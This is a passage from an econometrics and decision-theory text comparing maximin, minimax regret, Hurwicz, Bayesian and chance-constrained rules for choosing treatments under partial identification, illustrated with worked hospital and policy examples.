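In the two-group example with the 0.15 limit, suppose a hospital treated a random tenth of group 1 for one year. The average value across both groups could fall by at most 0.0025 that year. If treatment turned out to work as well as the limit allows, treating everyone in later years would gain 0.125 a year.

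The maximin gain rule rejects this trial, and would reject it even if the gain included future years. In the worst case, treatment is harmful, the hospital learns this and returns to the baseline, and the total gain is −0.0025. Keeping the baseline throughout guarantees a gain of zero. Learning is beneficial only under the favourable models, which don't affect the worst-case gain.

A hospital that wanted to learn could set a limit on the worst-case loss, such as 0.0025, and run the most informative trial within that limit. This would keep most of the protection, but it would be a different rule.

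### What the axioms support

The best-known formal defence of maximin is Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. It starts from conditions on a person's preferences between acts, where an act specifies what the person gets in each state of the world. Some of these conditions are standard, such as completeness and transitivity. The distinctive ones are uncertainty aversion and certainty-independence.

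Uncertainty aversion is a preference for hedging. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, and you are indifferent between betting on red and betting on black for the same prize. If you toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on, your chance of winning is 50% whatever the urn contains. An uncertainty-averse person finds the coin toss at least as good as either bet and may strictly prefer it, while a Bayesian would be indifferent.

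Certainty-independence concerns sure things. If you prefer act f to act g, you must still prefer it after someone replaces the same fraction of each with an identical sure outcome. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person who meets all the conditions ranks acts by

$$J(f)=\min_{P\in C}\int u(f)\,dP$$

The person acts as if maximising the lowest expected value of utility u over a set C of probability distributions.

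The theorem supports the maximin value rule. It also supports the maximin gain rule when the baseline's value is known, because the two rules then rank policies identically. When the baseline's value is uncertain, the gain rule still favours hedges, such as Petrik and colleagues' coin toss between actions A and B, but it can violate certainty-independence. The example below has two models and a sure option with a 60% recovery rate.

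| Option | Recovery, model 1 | Recovery, model 2 | Worst-case value | Worst-case gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 70% | 50% | 0 |
| New policy | 45% | 85% | 45% | −5 |
| Half baseline, half sure option | 55% | 65% | 55% | −5 |
| Half new policy, half sure option | 52.5% | 72.5% | 52.5% | +2.5 |

Both rules prefer the baseline to the new policy. The value rule also prefers the half-baseline mixture to the half-new mixture, but the gain rule prefers the half-new mixture. Justifying the gain rule in such cases requires different axioms.

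Savochkin's *Mistake Aversion and a Theory of Robust Decision Making* comes closer. He studies people who discard any option that can't guarantee a certain level of utility relative to a default under every plausible probability distribution. This supports requiring a new policy to meet a minimum standard, which is a weaker requirement than always choosing the policy with the highest worst-case gain. The paper also takes the default as given, so it can't justify using current practice as the default.

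Axioms don't determine the model set either. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, the set C comes from the person's own preferences, and it need not match the set an econometrician derives from data. Manski draws this distinction when he says that Savage's axioms interpret choices and do not prescribe them. Maximin is also only one way to handle beliefs that do not fit a single prior. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) survey the wider literature on such beliefs in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*.

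### Duties and accountability

Many people think harming someone is worse than failing to help them. A doctor who replaces a working treatment with a worse one seems more at fault than a doctor who is slow to adopt a better one. This is a reason to compare a new policy with the baseline, and it applies even when the baseline's value is uncertain, a case the axioms don't cover.

But the duty not to harm is usually a duty to individuals, and the maximin gain rule protects only the population average. The duty also seems weaker when the baseline itself does harm. A court that keeps flagging people unnecessarily is harming them, not merely failing to help them. Most people who weigh harms more heavily than benefits would not do so without limit, whereas the maximin gain rule lets any possible average loss outweigh any possible gain.

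A more modest defence of the rule is accountability. An official who changes a working system may have to justify the decision to people it has harmed, which is easier if the change guaranteed an improvement. Analysts working for a hospital or a court may also have no authority to risk worse results. These are reasons to require strong evidence before a change, particularly one that is hard to reverse. They are weaker for a small trial that the hospital can stop.

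Officials also have an incentive to be too cautious, because patients harmed by a new policy can complain, while those who would have benefited from a rejected one usually never find out. An official who relies on the guarantee should be ready to defend the limits it depends on, such as the 0.05 cap.

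## Minimax regret against the best policy, and other criteria

Under the 0.15 limit, both maximin rules leave group 1 untreated because treatment could cause a loss of 0.05. The minimax regret rule treats the group because it also accounts for the possible gain of 0.25 from treatment.

### Regret against the oracle policy

Regret is now the gap between the value of the oracle policy and the value of the chosen policy under a given outcome model. The minimax regret rule makes the largest gap as small as possible:

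$$\pi^{\text{regret}}\in\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\max_{m\in M}\{V^*(m)-V(\pi,m)\},\qquad V^*(m)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',m)$$

Baseline regret has the same form, with V(π̃,m) in place of V\*(m). When the data identify the baseline's value, that term is constant in m, so minimizing maximum baseline regret gives the maximin value rule.

V\*(m) varies with m, so the proof of equivalence fails at its first step. In group 1, the best achievable mean is 0.60 if treatment does harm and 0.85 if treatment works as well as the limit allows. The oracle policy also changes, from treating nobody to treating everyone.

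Manski describes regret as a measure of how much worse a decision is because the truth is unknown. Opocher interprets worst-case regret as the most a policymaker could owe if they had to compensate everyone who got the wrong action for what they lost.

When the decision depends on a sample, expected regret is the average regret over possible samples. With two actions, it equals the probability of choosing the worse one times the resulting loss. In the earlier sampling example with 100 people per group, the maximin rule with point estimates treated group 1 in 23% of samples. If the group's true treated mean is 0.55, the expected regret for that group is 0.23 × 0.05, or about 0.012. If the true mean is 0.85, the rule withholds a good treatment in 77% of samples, and the expected regret is about 0.19.

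The 80% confidence band reduces the first figure to 0.002 but raises the second to 0.24. Protecting people against a change for the worse can therefore increase the largest regret.

### The rule for two actions

Suppose the mean outcome of action A lies between L_A and U_A, and that of action B between L_B and U_B. Any value in one range can occur with any value in the other. The ranges overlap enough that either action could be better.

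Giving everyone A is most costly when A is at its lowest and B at its highest, which makes the regret U_B − L_A. Giving everyone B has a maximum regret of U_A − L_B. If everyone must get the same action, the minimax regret rule therefore chooses A when

$$U_B-L_A<U_A-L_B \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{L_A+U_A}{2}>\frac{L_B+U_B}{2}$$

So minimax regret picks the action whose range has the higher midpoint, whereas the maximin value rule picks the one with the higher lower end. If A's range is 0.40 to 0.90 and B's is 0.50 to 0.70, minimax regret picks A and maximin picks B.

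A planner who can give different actions to similar people can do better still. Let s be the share who get B. If B is the better action, the people who got A lose out, and the regret is at most (1 − s)(U_B − L_A). If A is better, the regret is at most s(U_A − L_B). Raising s lowers the first amount and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

$$s=\frac{U_B-L_A}{(U_B-L_A)+(U_A-L_B)},\qquad \text{maximum regret}=\frac{(U_B-L_A)(U_A-L_B)}{(U_B-L_A)+(U_A-L_B)}$$

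This maximum is always lower than the maximum from giving everyone the same action. Manski calls splitting people between the actions diversification. A split guarantees that some people get the worse action, but it limits how many do. Splitting does not help under the maximin value rule, because the worst-case value of a mixture is a weighted average of L_A and L_B.

In group 1, A is no treatment, with a known mean of 0.60, and B is treatment, with a mean between 0.55 and 0.85. Maximum regret is 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05 if everyone is treated and 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25 if nobody is, so the all-or-nothing rule treats everyone. If the group can be split between A and B, the rule treats 0.25/0.30, or five sixths, of it, and maximum regret falls to about 0.042.

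### Losing the guarantee

Treating all of group 1 could lower the mean from the baseline's 0.60 to 0.55. Splitting the group does not restore the guarantee of doing at least as well as the baseline, since treating five sixths of it could still lower the mean to about 0.558.

A weaker guarantee still holds. A policy can never do worse than the baseline by more than its maximum regret, because the oracle is at least as good as the baseline under every model. In group 1, splitting could do worse than the baseline by its full maximum regret, about 0.042.

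Splitting can also take a treatment away from people who already get it. Group 2 has a known treated mean of 0.70 and an untreated mean between 0.45 and 0.75, so the effect of treatment has the same range as in group 1, from −0.05 to 0.25. The split again treats five sixths of the group, so the other sixth would lose a treatment that probably helps them, as a hedge against the possibility that it does not. The maximin gain rule would never withdraw a treatment for this reason.

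Regret is also sensitive to optimistic models. Suppose a current treatment succeeds in 40% of cases and nothing is known about a proposed replacement, so its success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Adopting the replacement has a maximum regret of 0.40 and rejecting it has a maximum regret of 0.60, so the all-or-nothing rule switches everyone to the replacement. It would do the same for any treatment with no evidence about its success rate, as long as current practice succeeds less than half the time.

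A defender of minimax regret can reply that the model set should exclude possibilities nobody believes, such as a random remedy curing everyone. That is reasonable, but the analyst then has to defend the upper ends of the ranges as carefully as the lower ones. In group 1, raising the ceiling on the treated mean from 0.85 to 1.00 without any new evidence would raise the treated share from 83% to 89%, but would not change the maximin rule's choice.

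### Many optimal rules

Sampling error complicates the problem further. *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (Qiu and Stoye, 2026) sets out a simple version. A policy's effect in the target population can differ from its effect in a study by at most k. The study gives a normally distributed estimate with standard error σ, and the planner minimises the largest expected regret before seeing the estimate.

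If k is at most about 1.25σ, the solution is to adopt the policy for everyone when the estimate is positive and for nobody otherwise. A planner who assumed that the policy had the same effect in both populations would do the same. Because this threshold rises with σ, a noisier study can make it optimal to ignore a given identification problem, which is hard to explain to a policymaker.

For larger k, the rules that Qiu and Stoye describe split the population for some estimates. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that infinitely many rules then have the same, lowest possible maximum regret. In their example of a country borrowing evidence from a similar one, k is 18.75 and σ is 3.9. One optimal rule raises the treated share in a straight line as the estimate rises, and another follows a normal curve:

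| Estimate from the similar country | Share treated, straight-line rule | Share treated, normal-curve rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 77% | 76% |
| 20 | 100% | 92% |
| 40 | 100% | 99.7% |

Both rules have a maximum regret of about 9.4, which occurs when the true effect in the similar country is zero. In that case, both rules treat half the population on average. Any mixture of the two is also optimal. Adopting the policy whenever the estimate is positive is not optimal, because its maximum regret is about 12.5.

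At an estimate of 40, both rules assign the policy to all or nearly all of the population, while the maximin plan in the same example rejects it whatever the data. But at an estimate of 20, the criterion does not determine whether 8% of the population should be left out of the policy. Montiel Olea and colleagues think this matters little to people who take minimax regret as a full account of their preferences, because they are indifferent between the rules. The lack of a single answer may still make the recommendations harder to communicate.

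They propose choosing the rule that splits the population least often, and show that this is the straight-line rule within a class of rules whose treated share rises symmetrically with the estimate. The straight-line rule splits the population only when the estimated range for the target population includes zero. At least with these numbers, it also has lower worst-case regret than the normal-curve rule at almost every value of the true effect in the similar country.

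There are multiple solutions because the effect in the similar country is estimated with sampling error. If that effect were known exactly, the split derived above would be the only solution. The solution is therefore also unique for a planner who takes the worst case after seeing the data and treats the estimates as exact.

### Objections to splitting

Qiu and Stoye illustrate a fractional recommendation with a Colombian programme that subsidised university study for students above an ability threshold and within a wealth limit. Raising the ability threshold would save about $12,000 for each student excluded, but would lose the benefits for those who would no longer go to university. For the largest increase they consider, the estimated net loss was about $6,400 per student.

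The recommendation depends on how quickly the subsidy's effect can change with ability. Under the tightest limit Qiu and Stoye tried, the rule keeps the current threshold. Under the two looser limits, it raises the threshold with probability 11% or 24%. They acknowledge that applying the theory here takes some "leaps of faith", including treating the distribution of students as known.

An official may well be reluctant to change a national programme with 24% probability. Applying the change to a random 24% of students instead would treat equally able applicants differently. Montiel Olea and colleagues mention both this unfairness and the inconvenience of running two policies at once.

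Forbidding random choices does not solve the problem, because a planner could imitate a coin toss with an irrelevant feature of the data, such as whether the fourth decimal place of the estimate is odd. This rule would be technically non-random and have nearly the same regret, but it would be hard to defend. A planner who wants a sensible all-or-nothing rule has to accept a higher maximum regret.

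A random split is also an experiment, so it produces the evidence that maximin often fails to generate. This argument for splitting is most persuasive when the decision will come up again and is weak for a single, irreversible decision.

How often a planner should split also depends on how regret enters the calculation. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, square the regret before averaging it over samples, which penalises rules that occasionally go badly wrong. The best rule then always splits, even with no identification problem. If t is the estimate divided by its standard error, the treated share is

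$$\frac{e^{2a^*t}}{1+e^{2a^*t}}$$

The number a\* is 1.23 when the effect is fully identified, so the planner treats 92% of the population if the estimate is one standard error above zero. A wider range of possible effects makes a\* smaller and moves the treated share towards one half. Squaring regret removes the odd result that a planner should ignore a small identification problem, but it makes every recommendation fractional.

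### Dependence on the menu

Regret compares a policy with the best available alternative, so adding an option can change the ranking of two existing options. Suppose the illness in group 1 has one of two causes. The treatment works well against the first cause and badly against the second, and a new drug does the reverse. If everyone in the group must get the same option, the maximum regrets are as follows.

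| Option | Mean if the treatment works badly | Mean if it works well | Maximum regret without the drug | Maximum regret with the drug available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Treatment | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| New drug | 0.90 | 0.50 | not available | 0.35 |

The minimax regret rule chooses treatment when the drug is unavailable but no treatment when it is available, even though the treatment has not changed and the rule does not choose the drug. A lobbyist could therefore block the treatment by proposing the drug. The maximin value rule picks no treatment in both cases, because a policy's worst-case value does not depend on the other options. The maximin gain rule is stable for the same reason, as long as the baseline stays fixed.

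One reply is that the drug does matter, because if the treatment works badly, choosing it now means giving up an outcome of 0.90 that was not available before. But this explains only why every regret rises. Many people will still find it strange that the comparison between treatment and no treatment reverses.

Splitting the group between options removes the reversal in this example. Giving half the group the original treatment and half the drug leaves nobody untreated and has a maximum regret of 0.175, lower than that of any single option. The choice still depends on the menu, because adding the drug reduces the share who get the original treatment from five sixths to one half.

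Manski takes the set of options as fixed before the analysis begins, which avoids the problem when the law or the budget actually fixes that set. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* uses another partial remedy, comparing every candidate with the best unrestricted policy even if officials may use only simple rules. Excluding a complicated rule from the policy class then doesn't change the regret of the other policies, but adding a newly invented treatment still does.

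### When harm counts for more than benefit

The choice between a baseline and the oracle as the benchmark for regret has especially clear consequences when a decision-maker cares more about harming a patient than about failing to save one. Suppose 60% of patients survive without a treatment and 70% survive with it. Even a perfect trial can't show how many patients die with the treatment but would have survived without it, because nobody sees both outcomes for the same patient. The share harmed in this way could be anything from 0 to 30%, and the share saved is always 10 percentage points higher.

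Let saving a patient count as a gain of 1 and killing one as a loss of 2. If h is the harmed share, treatment has a net benefit of (0.10 + h) − 2h = 0.10 − h, which ranges from +0.10 to −0.20. The right decision now depends on the comparison policy:

| Comparison policy | Treat these patients? | Survival under treatment needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | No | 80% |
| Oracle | No | 73.3% |
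| Treat everyone | Yes | 60% |

Oracle regret gives weight to both the possible harms from treating and the possible losses from stopping treatment. As a criterion, it falls between regret against "treat nobody", which counts only the harms, and regret against "treat everyone", which counts only the losses.

*Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* applies these rules to right heart catheterisation, a diagnostic procedure in which doctors pass a tube into the artery to the lungs. The data cover 5,735 intensive-care patients, of whom 2,184 had the procedure. The procedure raised 30-day mortality by an estimated 4.5 percentage points on average, but some patients may have benefited.

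When killing a patient counted half as much as failing to save one, the rule based on comparison with "treat everyone" used the procedure on most patients, including most of those with a do-not-resuscitate order. The rule based on oracle regret used it on no one with such an order. As the weight on harm increased, the rule based on comparison with "treat nobody" eventually did not use the procedure at all, while the rules based on oracle regret were less extreme.

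The study also reports what share of patients each rule might harm or fail to help. Using the procedure on almost nobody might fail to help up to 25% of patients, and using it on almost everybody might harm up to 30%. A rule that weighed harm and benefit equally might harm up to 6% and fail to help just over 18%. These ranges are probably more useful to a hospital than a single recommendation, because they show doctors how each rule trades possible harm against missed benefit.

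The example also shows that a baseline can be implicit in the utility function. If an analyst scores every untreated patient as zero, "treat nobody" has a known value of zero, and the maximin value rule gives the same policy as the comparison with "treat nobody". If the analyst instead credits untreated patients for a harm avoided and penalizes them for a benefit missed, the value of "treat everyone" is known, and maximin gives the same policy as the comparison with "treat everyone".

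Zhang, Luo and He (2026), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes*, extend the approach to outcomes with ordered categories, such as poor, fair and good health. They divide people into those whom treatment would move to a better category and everyone else. Their unrestricted minimax regret policy treats when the midpoint of the range of possible values for the first group's share exceeds a threshold set by the utilities. If gains and losses count equally, the threshold is one half, so a range of 0.30 to 0.80, with a midpoint of 0.55, would justify treatment.

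### Optimistic criteria

The maximax rule chooses the policy with the highest best-case value. It treats group 1 because 0.85 is above 0.60, and it would do so even if treatment might be fatal. Few people would defend it for public policy, but it marks one end of a scale. The Hurwicz criterion, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, covers the rest by giving weight α to the best case and 1 − α to the worst:

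$$\max_\pi\;\Big\{\alpha\max_{m\in M}V(\pi,m)+(1-\alpha)\min_{m\in M}V(\pi,m)\Big\}$$

Setting α to 0 gives maximin and setting it to 1 gives maximax. In group 1, treatment has a score of 0.55 + 0.30α, so the rule chooses treatment when α is above one sixth. In *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, Cui (2021) points out that α = ½ gives the same choice as all-or-nothing minimax regret, since both compare midpoints. This equivalence holds when the two actions' outcomes can vary independently.

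The difficulty is deciding what α should be and who should set it. Cui suggests asking the people affected, since patients with the same characteristics may differ in how much risk they will accept. That could work for medical treatment but is less suitable for a court's flag, where the arrestee and the public bear different risks.

### Bayesian and robust Bayesian choice

A Bayesian with a uniform prior over group 1's range expects a treated mean of 0.70 and so treats everyone. Splitting the group offers no advantage, because one action has the higher expected value unless the two tie.

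This approach requires a full probability distribution over things the data can't reveal. Manski recommends it only to planners who find such a distribution credible. A planner who doesn't may still be willing to name several reasonable distributions. The robust Bayesian approach then takes the worst case over those distributions instead of over the models.

Suppose the treated mean in group 1 is either 0.85 or 0.55, and the planner thinks the probability that it is 0.85 is between 10% and 40%. The expected treated mean is then between 0.58 and 0.67. A planner who maximises the lowest expected value leaves the group untreated, because 0.58 is below the untreated mean of 0.60. A planner who minimises the largest expected regret treats five sixths of the group.

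The share is the same as before because treating five sixths gives a regret of about 0.042 whichever mean is true, so expected regret doesn't depend on the probabilities. Narrowing the range of probabilities changes the decision only if they all fall on one side of one sixth, where a Bayesian would be indifferent. For example, if they all lie between 20% and 40%, the planner treats everyone.

In *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024) study a version with one distribution for the quantities that data can identify and no restriction on the rest. They find that taking the worst case before seeing the data generally leads to a different rule than taking it after. Splitting can be optimal under both approaches. Under the after-data approach, it is required whenever the sign of the effect is undetermined at the values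 of the identified quantities that the planner considers possible. They do not aim to recommend either approach, and they assume for tractability that the identified quantities can take only two values.

### A limit on the chance of doing worse

Another approach keeps the existing policy as the baseline but allows a small probability that the new policy does worse. In *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (2023), Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai maximise expected value subject to a limit on that probability. Chance-constrained optimisation is the general term for optimising under a limit on a probability. They apply their method to a system that the US military used to assess security during the Vietnam War.

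One criterion is the probability that the new policy gives a worse expected outcome than the old one, calculated for each kind of case and averaged over the population. If belief is spread evenly over the range for group 1, treatment has a one-sixth probability of doing harm in that group. Treating both groups changes nothing for group 2, so the average risk is one twelfth, or about 8%. A 10% limit on this risk would allow the change, but a 5% limit would not.

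The maximin gain rule would block the change at any probability of harm, however small, unless gains elsewhere covered the loss. A limit on the probability of harm is a natural compromise for an official who finds that too strict. But the official would have to specify a probability distribution and choose the limit, and this approach doesn't account for how bad the harm would be. Averaging can also hide a concentrated risk. Here, the 8% figure combines a 17% risk for one group with no risk for the other.

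### Why no criterion is best in every sense

Cui argues that when the data do not determine the sign of an effect, a decision rule can be optimal only relative to a chosen criterion. Maximin gives the highest worst-case value, all-or-nothing minimax regret gives a lower maximum regret than maximin, and splitting lowers it further. The criteria agree when the data determine the sign. With the 0.05 limit, for example, group 1's treated mean is at least 0.65, so every criterion discussed here treats the group.

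The criteria can lead to different recommendations for the same person. Cui examined whether 3,010 young men in the United States would have earned more by continuing their education beyond high school, using the presence of a nearby college as an instrument. More education was the maximax choice for one of the men, but not the maximin or minimax regret choice.

In the same data, Cui started from the recommendations of a standard analysis that ignored hidden confounding and changed them only where the instrument's bounds determined the sign of the effect. This is the maximin gain rule with the standard recommendations as the baseline, and it changed the advice for 53 men. A baseline rule can therefore be used to check an existing analysis, even if it seldom overturns one.

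Cui also warns that dividing people into finer groups does not necessarily improve minimax regret decisions. In an invented population with two equal-sized groups, treatment raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points in both, but the instrument's bounds on the effect include zero for each group. The midpoint of the bounds, which is not an estimate of the effect, is positive for one group and negative for the other, so the rule wrongly denies treatment to the second. An analyst who pooled the groups would correctly have treated everyone.

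The guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline may be worth the missed improvements to an official who is held responsible for any deterioration. Minimax regret suits a planner who considers a missed benefit as bad as a harm of the same size. A Bayesian rule suits a planner whose probabilities others would accept.

For group 1 under the 0.15 limit, the criteria lead to these choices:

| Criterion | Input needed besides the model set | Share of group 1 treated |
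|---|---|---|
| Maximin value | None | None |
| Maximin gain | A baseline (here, no treatment) | None |
| Minimax regret, all or nothing | A fixed menu of options | Everyone |
| Minimax regret with splitting | A fixed menu, and permission to treat similar people differently | Five sixths |
| Maximax | None | Everyone |
| Hurwicz | A weight α on the best case | Everyone if α is above 1/6, nobody if it is below |
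| Bayesian | A probability distribution (here, even belief from 0.55 to 0.85) | Everyone |
| Robust Bayesian, lowest expected value | A set of distributions (here, a 10–40% chance of 0.85, otherwise 0.55) | None |
| Robust Bayesian, largest expected regret, with splitting | The same set of distributions | Five sixths |
| Limit on the chance of harm within the group | A baseline, a distribution (here, even belief) and a limit | Everyone if the limit is at least 1/6, otherwise nobody |
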